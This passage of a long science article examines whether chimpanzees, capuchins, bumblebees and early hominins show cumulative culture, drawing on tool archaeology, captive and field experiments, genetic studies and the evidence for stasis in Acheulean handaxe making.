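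A single monkey flake could pass for an Oldowan one, but a whole collection differs. The monkeys' flakes vary more in size, usually have a blunter angle at the struck edge, and more often have the stone's weathered outer skin all over one side. The monkeys' hammers mostly lost flakes from one face only, whereas Oldowan toolmakers often turned the stone and struck it from several sides. By two million years ago, hominins were also choosing fine-grained stone for flakes and harder stone for hammers. These differences suggest that hominins, unlike the monkeys, were making flakes on purpose.

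In one case a monkey seems to have used a flake. The flake is large, with impact marks on both faces and three smaller chips missing from one edge. No camera recorded what happened, but Proffitt and colleagues infer that a capuchin picked it up and used it as a small hammer, which would have made use of its weight rather than its edge. They know of no other report of a monkey producing a stone tool and using it.

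Wild capuchins produce usable cutting edges by accident when they pound stones, but nobody has seen them cut with one. If hominin flaking also began as an accident of pounding, as many archaeologists suspect, the important step was using the edge, because only then was there a reason to make a better one. It is unclear why capuchins haven't taken this step. They may not understand that the edge cuts, or they may have little to cut. Early hominins used flakes to butcher animals, but capuchins don't need a sharp edge to crack nuts.

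### An older site, and who made the tools

The oldest excavated tools of any living animal other than humans are chimpanzee hammers from the Taï Forest in Côte d'Ivoire. Chimpanzees there carry stones of 3 to 15 kilograms to *Panda* trees to crack their very hard nuts. Julio Mercader and colleagues excavated three sites and found tools about 4,300 years old, most of them at Noulo. Primate archaeology began at a better-known site nearby, Panda 100, but most of the tools there are modern. Proffitt, Haslam and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Revisiting Panda 100, the first archaeological chimpanzee nut-cracking site* that chimpanzees most likely left its 479 pieces between 1979 and 1996, while researchers were watching them. Only three stones from Panda 100 come from the much older layers.

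The large hammers from Noulo look like those chimpanzees use nearby today, as one would expect if nothing had improved. But comparing two moments 4,300 years apart can't show what happened in between.

Archaeologists have to infer who used the ancient stones. Science News' *Chimpanzee Stone Age* describes how Mercader's team did so. Three of its members first sorted 90 stones without knowing where each came from, and nearly always told the worked stones from naturally broken ones. The team then found starch on 31 of the African stones, mostly from nuts that only chimpanzees usually eat there. The team concluded that people had been there too, attributing 28 flaked pieces to them, and Mercader allowed that the chimpanzees might have learned to use stones by imitating people.

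To distinguish capuchin tools from human ones at Caju BPF2, Falótico and colleagues relied partly on the absence of human traces such as pottery, burnt patches and deliberately flaked stone. They counted a stone as a capuchin tool only if all the analysts agreed, and left out one large hammer that people might have used. Capuchin flakes have also raised doubts about whether people made the stones from Pedra Furada, an archaeological site near the monkeys' home, according to Scientific American's *Monkeys Make Stone “Tools” That Bear a Striking Resemblance to Early Human Artifacts*.

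Strict rules of this kind exclude lightly used stones, and monkeys with better aim mark their hammers less. If capuchins had become more accurate, archaeologists would have been more likely to miss their later tools. Archaeologists would also miss any improvement in the sticks that capuchins use, because sticks rot. The 3,000-year sequence comes from a single site, so it is weak evidence about capuchins elsewhere.

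The age of the chimpanzee tools also doesn't show how the skill survived. The Max Planck Society's *The Chimpanzee Stone Age* (2007) took the Noulo find as evidence that chimpanzees had passed on nut cracking socially for many generations. But the buried hammers would look the same if nut cracking were a latent solution. Experimenters have tried to settle this by giving nuts and stones to chimpanzees that had never seen another chimpanzee crack a nut.

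## Do chimpanzees build on one another's inventions?

Using different tools in a fixed order looks more like the work of several inventors than any other chimpanzee skill, including nut cracking. Some chimpanzees raid beehives inside trees this way. Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation* describes how they pound the hive open with one tool, break into the inner chamber with another, and swab up the honey with a third.

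Chimpanzees in the Congo region use a similar *tool set* to catch termites, according to the University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures*. A chimpanzee first pushes a strong stick through hard soil to make a tunnel to an underground nest. Then it pulls a long plant stem through its teeth until the end frays into a brush, presses the brush into a point, and threads it down the tunnel. Termites bite the brush to defend the nest, and the chimpanzee pulls the stem out and eats them.

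Chimpanzees probably fished with stems before they used digging sticks. A stem is useful by itself wherever a nest is already open, but a tunnel is no use to a chimpanzee with nothing to put down it. However, one chimpanzee might have invented both tools, and archaeologists can't look for earlier versions because sticks rot.

Chimpanzee communities also differ in their habits, as one would expect if chimpanzees learned habits from one another. Researchers have studied chimpanzees at more than 200 places in Africa, according to *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*. *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?* lists nut-cracking communities in Guinea, Côte d'Ivoire, Liberia and Sierra Leone. Almost no chimpanzees in East and Central Africa crack nuts, although they have nuts, and stones and roots to use as tools. Even in nut-cracking communities, some individuals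 never learn. At Bossou in Guinea, young chimpanzees start to open oil-palm nuts between the ages of three and a half and six.

Nodé-Langlois and colleagues reported in 2025 that young chimpanzees get more chances to learn tool use when older chimpanzees tolerate them close by and when they have a variety of tool users to watch. In one community in the Ugandan rainforest, Slania and colleagues found nearly 70 behaviours that chimpanzees appear to learn from one another, including ways of foraging, grooming, playing and caring for wounds. According to the Max Planck Society's *Overlooked breadth of chimpanzee culture*, this almost doubles earlier estimates for chimpanzees across Africa. However, chimpanzees could learn all of these behaviours from one another without improving any of them.

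### What the latent solutions account allows

According to Claudio Tennie's latent solutions account, young chimpanzees can learn where food is (*know-where*) and which objects matter (*know-what*) by watching others, but they do not copy *know-how*, the way to carry out a technique.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, summarise the evidence that supporters of this account rely on. Captive chimpanzees with no relevant experience have invented nut cracking and a way of scooping algae out of water, and captive gorillas have invented the wild gorillas' technique for eating nettles. In other experiments, apes failed to copy arbitrary human gestures. Supporters argue that if a captive ape can invent a skill by itself, the simplest assumption is that wild apes do so too.

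When captive chimpanzees reinvent a skill, that doesn't show how wild chimpanzees acquire it. Most adults could work out how to peel a hard-boiled egg, but nearly all of them first saw somebody else do it. Van Leeuwen and colleagues likewise point out that people learn a great many behaviours from others that they could have invented themselves.

### Inventive but poor at copying

The best-known evidence against accumulation in chimpanzees is an experiment that Lewis Dean and colleagues published in 2012. They gave a three-stage puzzle box to groups of chimpanzees, capuchins, and three- and four-year-old children. Solving each stage opened the way to the next and produced a better reward. After 30 hours, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and no capuchin reached it in 53 hours. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it. Children who did well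 had more often copied other children or been given instructions or rewards by them. Dean and colleagues saw no teaching, imitation or sharing in the other two species.

Some of the gap may come from the children's experience and language. Preschool children have handled toys with doors and buttons for years, and they can tell each other what to press. The experiment shows that groups of children can build up a solution that the groups of chimpanzees did not, but it can't separate the effect of copying from the effects of language and familiarity with gadgets.

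Vale, McGuigan and colleagues, in *Why do chimpanzees have diverse behavioral repertoires yet lack more complex cultures?*, investigated whether chimpanzees lack more complex cultures because they invent too little or because they copy too little. They tested 53 captive chimpanzees, 45 in eight social groups and eight alone, on a puzzle box with four levels, each with four exits for the food. The nearest level held carrot, which chimpanzees could reach with their fingers. The second held orange and needed a stick. The third held apple and needed a longer tool, which a chimpanzee could make by slotting two pieces together or unfolding a hinged one. The last held strawberry, their favourite, and was designed to need a long tool with a hook.

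Each group had the box for eight hours. Vale and colleagues counted an invention whenever a chimpanzee first succeeded with a combination of tool, exit and level that it had not seen another chimpanzee use. By this generous count, 27 chimpanzees made 140 inventions. Some got strawberries without a hook, for example by pressing on a bolt with a joined tool until it turned. But the inventors repeated only about half of their inventions, and chimpanzees that had watched reproduced only 27 of the 140, mostly ways of getting carrot by hand. They reproduced 11 of the 94 inventions that involved a tool, and only one of those 11 was at the apple level.

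Joining tools did not spread. Of the 42 chimpanzees tested in groups, four got apple with a joined tool. Three of them had joined tools in experiments years earlier, and the fourth used one that an experienced chimpanzee had already put together. Their companions could see them repeatedly collecting apple, but none learned to make the tool and use it on the box. In the first hour, the groups collected more food than the chimpanzees tested alone, but their solutions were no more advanced. The only chimpanzee that made a joined tool and got apple with it in that hour was tested alone.

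These chimpanzees came up with many ideas but lost most of them. Something similar seems to happen in the wild. Vale and colleagues cite a long-term study in which only about a third of newly observed behaviours later appeared in other members of the community.

Vale and colleagues caution that the chimpanzees they tested in groups were 14 to 54 years old, whereas wild chimpanzees learn nut cracking when they are much younger. Some may have been content with orange. The box also had 16 exits, so each chimpanzee had something to explore alone and less reason to study a neighbour. The experiment therefore shows that adult chimpanzees in captivity don't readily copy a better tool within eight hours. It is much weaker evidence about what a young chimpanzee could learn from its mother over several years.

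### Can a chimpanzee reinvent nut cracking?

Koops, Soumah and colleagues (2022), in *Field experiments find no evidence that chimpanzee nut cracking can be independently innovated*, tested whether wild chimpanzees would invent nut cracking on their own. The chimpanzees of Seringbara, in the Nimba Mountains of Guinea, do not crack nuts, although some of their neighbours do. In four experiments, the researchers left out palm nuts with stones, a bunch of palm fruit, and nuts that were already cracked, to show that there was food inside. According to van Leeuwen and colleagues, about 20 chimpanzees made about 100 visits over more than a year, and none of them learned to crack a nut.

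According to the University of Zurich, Koops took this to mean that chimpanzees need a model to learn from, and that humans may share the origins of cumulative culture with them. Critics replied that the Seringbara chimpanzees may not have wanted the nuts, or even eaten the ones that were already open, so they may have had no reason to invent a way of getting at them. A hundred visits by 20 animals is also only about five each, which is very little practice for a skill that takes young chimpanzees years to learn. Koops and colleagues also did not show that the same chimpanzees would have learned with a model.

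Captive tests have not settled whether chimpanzees can learn to crack nuts without copying others. *Testing the individual and social learning abilities of task-naïve captive chimpanzees* reports tests in which no chimpanzee cracked nuts with a tool. In an earlier experiment by another team, a chimpanzee named Mawa did crack nuts, apparently without copying anyone. Mawa learned so quickly that the team assumed it had practised before. If it hadn't, at least one chimpanzee can learn to crack nuts without copying.

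Nut cracking by chimpanzees in Cameroon, far from the West African communities, would also suggest that chimpanzees invented the technique more than once. But researchers there inferred nut cracking from tools they found and sounds they heard, and people may have left the tools.

Chimpanzees' failure to invent a technique is also weaker evidence than it seems that they have to copy it. *Exploring the role of individual learning in animal tool-use* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could get food by modifying a tool. Five chimpanzees tested alone worked out only part of the sequence, but some members of a group that had no trained demonstrator then discovered all of it.

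### Learning what nobody had solved alone

van Leeuwen and colleagues designed their experiment to answer the main complaints about the one at Seringbara. They worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at Chimfunshi, a sanctuary in Zambia where the animals live in large wooded enclosures. Each group got a kind of vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer against a spring and hold it open, drop the ball into a hole in the drawer, and let the drawer slide back. The machine then released a few peeled peanuts. About 75 balls lay around it.

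For three months no chimpanzee worked out how to use the machine. They clearly wanted the peanuts, because both groups once broke the lid off and ate the supply. The researchers then left the machines in place for another eight months, with less careful checks, and never found a ball inside. Next they trained one female from each group for about 20 minutes a day on eight days, and let the others watch her use the machine in 39 two-hour sessions. Over two months, 14 of the other 64 chimpanzees learned to work it.

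All 14 chimpanzees that learned to work the machine had watched others succeed from close by at least nine times before their own first success. One female, Rachel, had seen nine successes and went on to work the machine 926 times, while Renate saw 406 and never managed it. To test whether watching helped, van Leeuwen and colleagues compared the order in which chimpanzees learned with the number of successes each had seen. Those that had seen more tended to learn sooner, as expected if watching helps. The size of the effect is uncertain, since watching could account for anywhere from 18.5 per cent to all of the learning.

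The claim that the chimpanzees could not have solved the machine alone is less certain. Even if one chimpanzee in 50 could solve it in three months, the chance that all 66 would fail is about one in four. Thieves also stole most of the recordings from the first three months, so a record of hundreds of attempts is lost. In the second phase, besides the addition of a trained companion, the machine was fixed to the fence by the indoor quarters and a person supplied the peanuts. Neither group tried this arrangement without a trained companion.

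None of this makes it likely that 14 chimpanzees would have succeeded in two months without a demonstrator to watch. It is less clear what they learned from watching. They may have copied the sequence of actions, which Tennie argues they cannot do, or they may have learned only that the balls belong in the drawer and worked out the rest themselves. Van Leeuwen and colleagues lean towards copying, but say that settling it will take further experiments.

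For *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Three colonies had access to closed boxes for three hours a day, two of them for 12 days and one for 24, and no bee opened one. Even in training, bees would not touch the blue tab until the researchers temporarily put sugar under it as well.

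Bridges and colleagues then paired trained bees with 15 untrained ones. Five of the 15 learned to open the box, although nobody had rewarded them for pushing the blue tab. All five had been paired with a trained bee that squeezed past both tabs in one continuous movement. None of the five bees whose partner pushed the tabs separately learned. The learners tended to walk right behind their partner, so they squeezed through the same gap and reached the sugar. They could pick up the technique this way without imitating anything.

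Only two of the bees that learned to open the box later opened ten or more boxes alone, and Bridges and colleagues allow that one bee in a million might solve it by itself. But if the result holds, the ability to learn skills an individual could not work out alone does not set humans apart, and it is not enough to produce cumulative culture. Bumblebee colonies in temperate regions die out each year, and the surviving young queens have little chance to learn from experienced foragers.

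People devised the skills in both experiments. No chimpanzee came up with the vending-machine sequence and no bee came up with the two pushes, so neither experiment shows how a wild population would first acquire such a skill. It would have to develop in small steps, each within reach of an animal that had already learned the previous ones. Neither experiment tested that part of cumulative culture.

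Chimpanzees may also be unable to learn some skills even when someone demonstrates them. In *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools*, humans gave four adult chimpanzees at Chimfunshi six kinds of help, but none learned to make or use a sharp flake. The sample was small, and humans may be poor demonstrators for chimpanzees.

### Tracing tool sets through genes

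The most direct attempt to find accumulation in the wild used DNA. Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024) based *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture* on the fact that male chimpanzees stay in the community where they were born, while females usually leave when they mature, taking their genes and whatever they have learned with them. Communities that share a skill because migrants spread it should therefore also show genetic signs of past contact, but there is no reason to expect those signs if the communities invented it separately.

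Gunasekaram and colleagues first used genetic data from 240 chimpanzees at 35 study sites, covering all four subspecies. Long stretches of identical DNA indicate recent common ancestors, because the stretches get broken up over generations. The researchers used these stretches to trace links between communities over about the last 5,000 years. They traced links back about 15,000 years using genetic variants that are rare overall but found in particular groups.

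They then recorded which of 15 foraging behaviours occurred at each site and sorted the behaviours into three grades of complexity. The simplest needed no tool. The next needed a single tool, such as a wad of leaves for soaking up water from a tree hole. The most complex needed a tool set, like the ones for honey and termites.

Finally, Gunasekaram and colleagues compared the map of genetic links with the map of behaviours. The simplest behaviours did not follow the genetic links, as expected if chimpanzees often reinvent them. Tool sets followed the links closely, even between communities that are now far apart. When one site had a tool set and another had a simpler version, usually one of its components, the two sites also tended to show genetic evidence of past contact. The researchers infer that chimpanzees built the complex versions by adding to or modifying simpler ones.

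Thomas Morgan, an anthropologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that this was the best evidence yet that wild chimpanzee traditions are cultural and have evolved cumulatively. The difference between simple and complex behaviours is the strongest part of the case. If complex behaviours were linked to the genes only because related chimpanzees tend to live in similar places and so eat similar things, the simple behaviours should have been linked to the genes too.

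Other explanations remain possible. Related chimpanzees might share an inherited aptitude for complicated manipulation, which would matter for tool sets but not for sponging up water. The maps, like the map of the crows' pandanus tools, also can't show which version came first. If migrants had carried a whole tool set from place to place and some communities had later lost part of it, the simple and complex versions would be linked in much the same way. And a match between genes and tool sets doesn't show whether the residents copied the newcomer's technique or only became interested in what she was doing.

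Even by their own interpretation, Gunasekaram and colleagues found only a few instances of accumulation, and they say that it "remained incipient" in chimpanzees. They attribute this to how seldom communities exchange members. One community may have a good digging stick and another, two valleys away, a good brush, but the two skills come together only if a young female learns one before she leaves and her new community pays attention to her. Andrea Migliano, one of the senior researchers, adds that rigid hierarchies and the lack of spoken language limit how much chimpanzees can pass on, according to Scientific American. Gunasekaram and colleagues propose that groups in the genus *Homo* exchanged members much more freely and came to depend on it, a hypothesis that chimpanzee DNA cannot test.

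### Which observation would decide it?

Both camps accept that chimpanzees learn from one another, that their communities have lasting traditions, and that their technology has changed very little compared with human technology. They disagree about whether chimpanzees copy know-how and whether any wild skill is beyond what a chimpanzee could reinvent. An experiment that proved copying would undermine Tennie's account, but it would not show that chimpanzees have ever accumulated improvements. Van Leeuwen and colleagues also doubt that accumulation requires copying know-how, because a less exact form of learning may be enough for passing on tools.

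Seeing a chimpanzee learn an improvement from another and then improve on it further would settle the question. Suppose a young female brought a digging stick to a community that only fished in open termite nests, and the residents began using digging sticks after watching her. If one of them later found a better way to dig, and the next generation kept it and got more termites for the same effort, that would be cumulative culture under the weak definition. Under the strict definition, chimpanzees in communities without the digging stick would also have to fail to find the better method, given the same kind of nests and plenty of time.

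The closest anyone has come to seeing chimpanzees build on one another's inventions is in the Budongo forest in Uganda, where researchers saw members of the Sonso community begin to soak up water with moss. Vale and colleagues describe this as an apparent modification of the older habit of using leaves. Nobody has reported a further change built on it.

An experiment could be quicker than waiting for new generations, since chimpanzees take more than a decade to grow up. Researchers could introduce a skill to a group, as van Leeuwen and colleagues did, and then add a stage to the machine that only an animal able to do the earlier steps could discover. If a chimpanzee that had learned the skill from its companions found the new stage, and others learned it in turn, researchers would have seen chimpanzees build on one another's inventions. If none did, Tennie's side would have a stronger case,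 though sceptics could still say that the chimpanzees needed more time.

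## How much did the handaxe change in more than a million years?

Because stone lasts, archaeologists can compare early and late handaxes, which they can't do with chimpanzees' termite sticks. In East Africa and the Levant, toolmakers got better at thinning, shaping and sharpening handaxes until about a million years ago, but hardly improved afterwards. Over the whole period in which they made handaxes, hominins also began to make bone tools, wooden spears and fire. The phrase "a million years of stasis" therefore describes the handaxe better than it describes hominin technology in general.

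### Making and using a handaxe

Some of the best evidence of how hominins made handaxes comes from Boxgrove, a site in southern England about 480,000 years old. Heaps of waste flakes still lie roughly where the makers dropped them. Parfitt and Bello (2026), in *The earliest elephant-bone tool from Europe*, describe how the toolmakers collected stones for hammers at the foot of a cliff and tested lumps of flint by knocking pieces off them. The toolmakers then struck flakes from both faces of a good lump with a stone hammer until they had a thick, rough version of the tool.

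Thinning it was harder, because each flake has to travel well across the face without breaking off short or taking the far edge with it. The Boxgrove toolmakers switched to antler and bone hammers, which gave them more control, and prepared the edge where the next blow would fall. They often finished by striking a flake off along the tip, which left a straight and very sharp edge, and they resharpened the edge when it went blunt. One hammer that they probably used for resharpening is an 11-centimetre piece of elephant bone with tiny chips of flint still stuck in its surface.

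People readily understand how to make a symmetrical tool but still find it difficult after 90 hours of training, according to Archaeology Magazine's *Could Toolmaking Abilities Be Linked to Speech?* For *Stone toolmaking difficulty and the evolution of hominin technological skills*, Muller, Shipton and Clarkson (2022) filmed an expert making handaxes and three other kinds of stone technology. One was Levallois, the best-known method of preparing a core to yield a flake of a planned form, which largely replaced the handaxe. The expert had to hit a smaller target to make a handaxe. The part of the edge removed with each flake typically measured 38 square millimetres, compared with 80 for Levallois. Levallois was more intricate, with more flakes and more changes of hammer, but it did not require more precise blows. These figures come from a single expert, whose strengths may have differed from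 those of early hominins.

Hominins used at least some handaxes to cut up animals. Parfitt and Bello cite a study of wear on the Boxgrove handaxes that found traces of butchery and none of the damage that woodworking or digging usually leaves. Scott and Lee (2026), in *Getting a Handle on Technological Complexity in the Acheulean*, argue that a handaxe with a handle makes an excellent heavy woodworking tool. Their argument doesn't show that hominins attached handles, but the Boxgrove study doesn't rule it out, because it covers only one site and uses probably varied over such a long time. If some handaxes did have wooden handles, archaeologists have been studying only part of those tools.

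### When it began, when it ended, and what to call it

The oldest handaxes with widely accepted dates are 1.76 to 1.68 million years old and come from Kenya, Ethiopia and Tanzania, according to *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026). These are unlikely to be the first ever made, so Key also estimates statistically that handaxes originated 1.82 million years ago. The method extrapolates from the gaps between known dates, and biologists use it to estimate when a species died out from its last few sightings. The oldest handaxe sites are close together in time, which suggests that handaxes did not originate much earlier. But *Random walks in handaxe knapping before 1.2 million years ago* (Méndez-Quintas, Melis and colleagues, 2026) dates the first Acheulean tools to about 1.95 million years ago, at Melka Kunture, a group of sites in the Ethiopian highlands.

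Handaxes reached southern India by about 1.5 million years ago, and related large cutting tools appeared in Spain around 900,000 years ago. Hominins in southern China were making handaxes by about 780,000 years ago, although archaeologists disagree about whether they inherited the design or invented it independently. No one has reported handaxes of this period from central Europe.

The Acheulean also ended at different times in different regions. *What Is the Acheulean?* (Moncel, Cucart-Mora and colleagues, 2026) dates its end to 350,000 to 200,000 years ago in western Europe and South Asia and later in eastern Asia, but also mentions handaxes in parts of Spain until 180,000 years ago. Extrapolating from the youngest known sites gives an end date of about 170,000 years ago for Africa and the Near East, 141,000 to 130,000 for Europe, and as late as 57,000 to 53,000 for Asia. Some archaeologists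 do not accept the youngest Asian sites as Acheulean.

That objection raises the question of what counts as Acheulean. Moncel and colleagues' paper reports on a workshop in Paris in November 2025, where about 20 specialists discussed the term and found that they used it differently. One traditional test is whether a collection contains handaxes, but most Acheulean collections contain few large tools of any kind, and some contain none. Another test is whether the makers could strike large flakes to shape into tools. Participants also pointed to other habits, including planned ways of working stone, specialised hunting and fire-making, though they did not expect to find all of these at every site.

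The workshop divided the Acheulean into three rough phases: an early one from about 1.9 to 1 million years ago, a middle one until about 500,000 years ago with standardised tools made on large flakes, and a late one with more innovation and stronger regional styles. The phases don't fit everywhere, since many handaxes from eastern Asia date to the late phase but look like those of an earlier one. The participants broadly agreed to keep "Acheulean" as a label for a family of technological practices, and concluded that it "must not be considered as a single phenomenon."

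The hominins who made handaxes also changed. Key notes that nearly all researchers attribute the early ones to *Homo erectus*, whose fossils disappear from the African record about 900,000 years ago. Later hominins, whose features were closer to those of modern humans, kept making handaxes for hundreds of thousands of years.

### Thinner and more regular, up to a point

The idea that handaxes steadily improved dates from 1872, when the French prehistorian Gabriel de Mortillet introduced the name Acheulean and placed well-worked handaxes after cruder ones in a single line of progress. Researchers still disagree about whether he was right. *The Mirror Cracked* describes one school that thinks tools advanced in step with the brain and another that thinks tools lagged behind it. According to *High handaxe symmetry at the beginning of the European Acheulian*, some researchers deny that there was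 any trend.

Early and late handaxes differ on average. Parfitt and Bello describe the early ones as thicker and less symmetrical, with a few deep scars where large flakes came off. Late ones are often symmetrical even when seen edge-on, and their faces have many shallow scars from careful thinning. The contrast is sharp in Britain. One group there, partly dating from 663,000 to 621,000 years ago, has thick profiles and zigzag edges. Another, from 524,000 to 478,000 years ago, consists of finely made ovals with straight edges.

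The choice of handaxes can bias comparisons like this. Muller, Sharon and Grosman point out in *The Skills of Handaxe Making* that claims about hominin skill often rest on the most beautiful handaxes. Comparing the finest late handaxes with ordinary early ones will give the appearance of progress.

A better test is to measure many handaxes in the same way. Muller, Shipton and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of cognitive evolution on handaxe making skill in the Acheulean*, used 1,108 three-dimensional scans of handaxes from 12 sites in East Africa's Great Rift Valley and the southern Levant to calculate how well the makers had thinned, shaped and sharpened each one. Skill rose during the first half of the Acheulean, and the most skilfully made handaxes in the sample began to appear by about a million years ago. After that, neither larger brains nor better stone noticeably affected how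 well hominins made them. Even the earlier toolmakers seem to have aimed at balance between the two faces. Makers achieved this balance more often than any other difficult feature, and did so routinely in the second half of the Acheulean.

This is the strongest evidence both that handaxes improved and that the improvement stopped. But it comes from only twelve sites spanning well over a million years, and the measurements show how well the handaxes were made, not how well they cut. Parfitt and Bello only speculate that refined handaxes like those from Boxgrove may have been better for butchery and easier to carry. The rise in skill therefore doesn't establish cumulative culture, even under the weak definition, especially since Muller and colleagues attribute part of it to the evolution of the mind.

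Méndez-Quintas and colleagues' study of 64 handaxes from Melka Kunture shows how easily local differences could be mistaken for a trend. The handaxes came from two sites 3.5 kilometres apart, both older than 1.2 million years. At one site, Simbiro, the makers removed an average of at least 39 flakes from each handaxe in a lower layer but only 16 from the cruder, younger handaxes in the layer above. They had also switched from obsidian, a volcanic glass, to coarser volcanic rock. At the other site, Atebella II, the makers used the coarser rock for most of their handaxes and still removed at least 43 flakes on average.

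Méndez-Quintas and colleagues conclude that local stone and the task at hand explain the form of handaxes better than any progress in skill. But 64 handaxes from one district can't rule out a slow improvement over 800,000 years, because a long-term improvement can include short-term declines. The study does show that a trend drawn through a dozen sites could shift if people at one or two of them had poor stone or little need for a fine tool.

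European handaxes don't show a single line of improvement either. At la Noira in France, handaxes were already highly symmetrical about 700,000 years ago, at or near the start of the European Acheulean, so they are older than the crude British group. Parfitt and Bello suggest that different groups of hominins made the crude and the later British handaxes. If so, the later ones may be the work of newcomers who already had the necessary skills, rather than an improvement made in Britain. Muller and colleagues' sample includes no European sites, so it can't show whether the best handaxes from Boxgrove surpassed the best made in Africa half a million years earlier.

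### What else hominins were making

The handaxe was only one of their tools. The list below gives the earliest evidence for other changes during the Acheulean. The date for making fire comes from *Earliest evidence of making fire* (Davis, Hatch and colleagues, 2025), and the other dates come from Key.

| New technology or technique | Earliest evidence, in years ago |
|---|---|
| Regular manufacture of bone tools | 1.5 million |
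| Use of fire | Possibly 1.5 to 1 million; certainly by 780,000 |
| Cores prepared to give large flakes of a planned form | About 900,000 |
| Barbed bone points | 800,000 |
| Preparing the stone's edge before a blow | About 500,000 |
| Wooden structures, digging sticks and spears | At least 400,000 |
| Making fire | More than 400,000 |
| Prepared cores used to make handaxes themselves | 400,000 |

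The evidence for making fire comes from Barnham in eastern England. Davis and colleagues found a patch of reddened clay about half a metre across and, close by, four handaxes shattered by heat. In their experiments, heating similar soil a dozen or more times came closest to reproducing the clay's magnetic properties, which suggests a hearth rather than a wildfire.

The site also contained two fragments of pyrite, a mineral that gives off sparks when struck against flint. Pyrite is so rare in the area that geologists found none among 121,000 stones from 26 local sites, so Davis and colleagues conclude that somebody brought it there. The evidence that people used fire at Barnham is much stronger than the evidence that they made it, which depends largely on those two fragments. One of them lay on the surface of the ancient soil and may have moved. The next direct evidence of fire-making is some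 350,000 years younger and suggests a new use for handaxes. It comes from a few dozen Neanderthal handaxes from France that bear marks like those left by striking pyrite.

Archaeologists have certainly missed a great deal, since bone dissolves in acid soils and wood rarely lasts. The oldest known bone and antler hammers, for example, come from Boxgrove and are about 480,000 years old. But Méndez-Quintas and colleagues infer from the scars on most of the Atebella handaxes that the makers used soft hammers more than 1.2 million years ago. If they are right, hominins used such hammers for over 700,000 years without leaving one that archaeologists have recognised. Every date in the table is therefore a minimum age. Because older things have had longer to rot, the table would tend to look fuller towards the end even if hominins had invented things at a constant rate. This complicates the claim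 that technology became more complex faster after about 600,000 years ago, although that claim rests on stone tools, which don't rot.

Some of these techniques built on others. The toolmakers at Boxgrove used one hammer to shape the elephant bone, then used the bone as a hammer to sharpen flint. A study of the handaxe's outline would not reveal this kind of change.

### Lost and brought back

If hominins in some places forgot how to make handaxes and others later reinvented them, the Acheulean would be several separate traditions instead of one long one. A lack of change in handaxes would then be weak evidence on whether improvements accumulate, because each group would have started from nothing.

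Key (2024), in *Regional extinction(s) but continental persistence in European Acheulean culture*, tested this on 82 dated sites in Europe by checking whether the gap in time between one handaxe site and the next was surprisingly long, given the spacing of the sites before or after it. Such a gap suggests that handaxe making had stopped. Similarly, if buses have come every ten minutes all morning, a 15-minute wait is unremarkable, but a two-hour wait suggests that the service has stopped.

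Key examined 239 gaps, for Europe as a whole and for separate regions, and found 18 that might indicate a loss. He considers five reliable. Four are in northern Europe and seem to match cold glacial periods, when ice and scarce food may have driven people south. The fifth is in Spain and Portugal, between about 850,000 and 500,000 years ago. He suggests that people from Italy may have brought handaxes back there. He found no clear break for Europe as a whole.

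With 239 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about 12 positive results, so a few of the 18 gaps are weak evidence by themselves. The Iberian loss is the best supported, because only it remained significant when Key allowed for uncertainty in the dates. The climate record gives some support to the northern losses, though handaxe makers were at Canterbury in England during at least one cold period, about 437,000 years ago.

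Handaxes could also disappear from a region while people still lived there. At Barnham, the lower layers contain cores and simple flakes but no handaxes. Handaxes appear only in the soil above, later in the same warm period, and Davis and colleagues think a different group had moved in.

An earlier study by Key found no significant breaks near the beginning or end of the Acheulean in Africa and Eurasia. A single tradition would leave a record without gaps, but so would hominins who kept reinventing the handaxe wherever they needed one. We can't tell which happened from the dates alone, and researchers trying to explain why the handaxe changed so little disagree about whether each generation had to copy it from the last.

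### How accurate is "a million years of stasis"?

The basic design of the handaxe hardly changed between 1.7 million and 300,000 years ago. Judging by evidence from Africa and the Levant, makers' skill rose for roughly 700,000 years and then levelled off for about as long or longer. The second period can fairly be called "stasis" if the word means no lasting trend. Individual handaxes varied a good deal throughout both periods.

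The phrase is misleading when applied to everything hominins made. Part of the apparent lack of change comes from how archaeologists sort their finds. Key's European study, for example, left out sites where prepared cores are found with handaxes, because prepared cores define the next period. That is a reasonable way to date a tradition, but it excludes some of the most inventive handaxe makers from the Acheulean by definition.

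Change was nevertheless extremely slow. The table lists eight new technologies or techniques in 1.1 million years, or roughly one every 140,000 years. Even if archaeologists have found only one in ten hominin innovations, there would still be about 14,000 years between innovations, which is longer than the whole history of farming.

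## Why did the handaxe change so little?

Hominins made hardly any lasting improvement to the handaxe's basic design in over a million years, but they also kept it from drifting into something else. Several proposed explanations account for only one of these facts. The lack of drift is more surprising, because small copying errors alone should have changed the handaxe beyond recognition.

### How far copying errors should have carried it

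Suppose a toolmaker tries to make a handaxe exactly as long as her teacher's, without a ruler. People can't see a difference in length of less than about 3 per cent, so her copy will usually be slightly too long or too short. Her pupil then copies her handaxe and makes a new error.

Each copy multiplies the length by a number close to one, such as 1.03 or 0.97. Logarithms turn these multiplications into additions, so the logarithm of the length goes up or down by about 0.03 in each generation. The variances of independent steps add up, so after *n* generations the log length has a variance of *n* × 0.03² and a standard deviation of 0.03 × √*n*.

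After 100 generations, or about 2,000 years at 20 years each, the spread is 0.3, so about two-thirds of the lines of copyists would be making handaxes within a factor of 1.35 of the original length. After 10,000 generations, or 200,000 years, the spread is 3, or a factor of about 20. If the first handaxe was 13 centimetres long, about a third of the lines would be making handaxes longer than 2.6 metres or shorter than 7 millimetres. Hominins made handaxes for about 1.4 million years, seven times as long as this.

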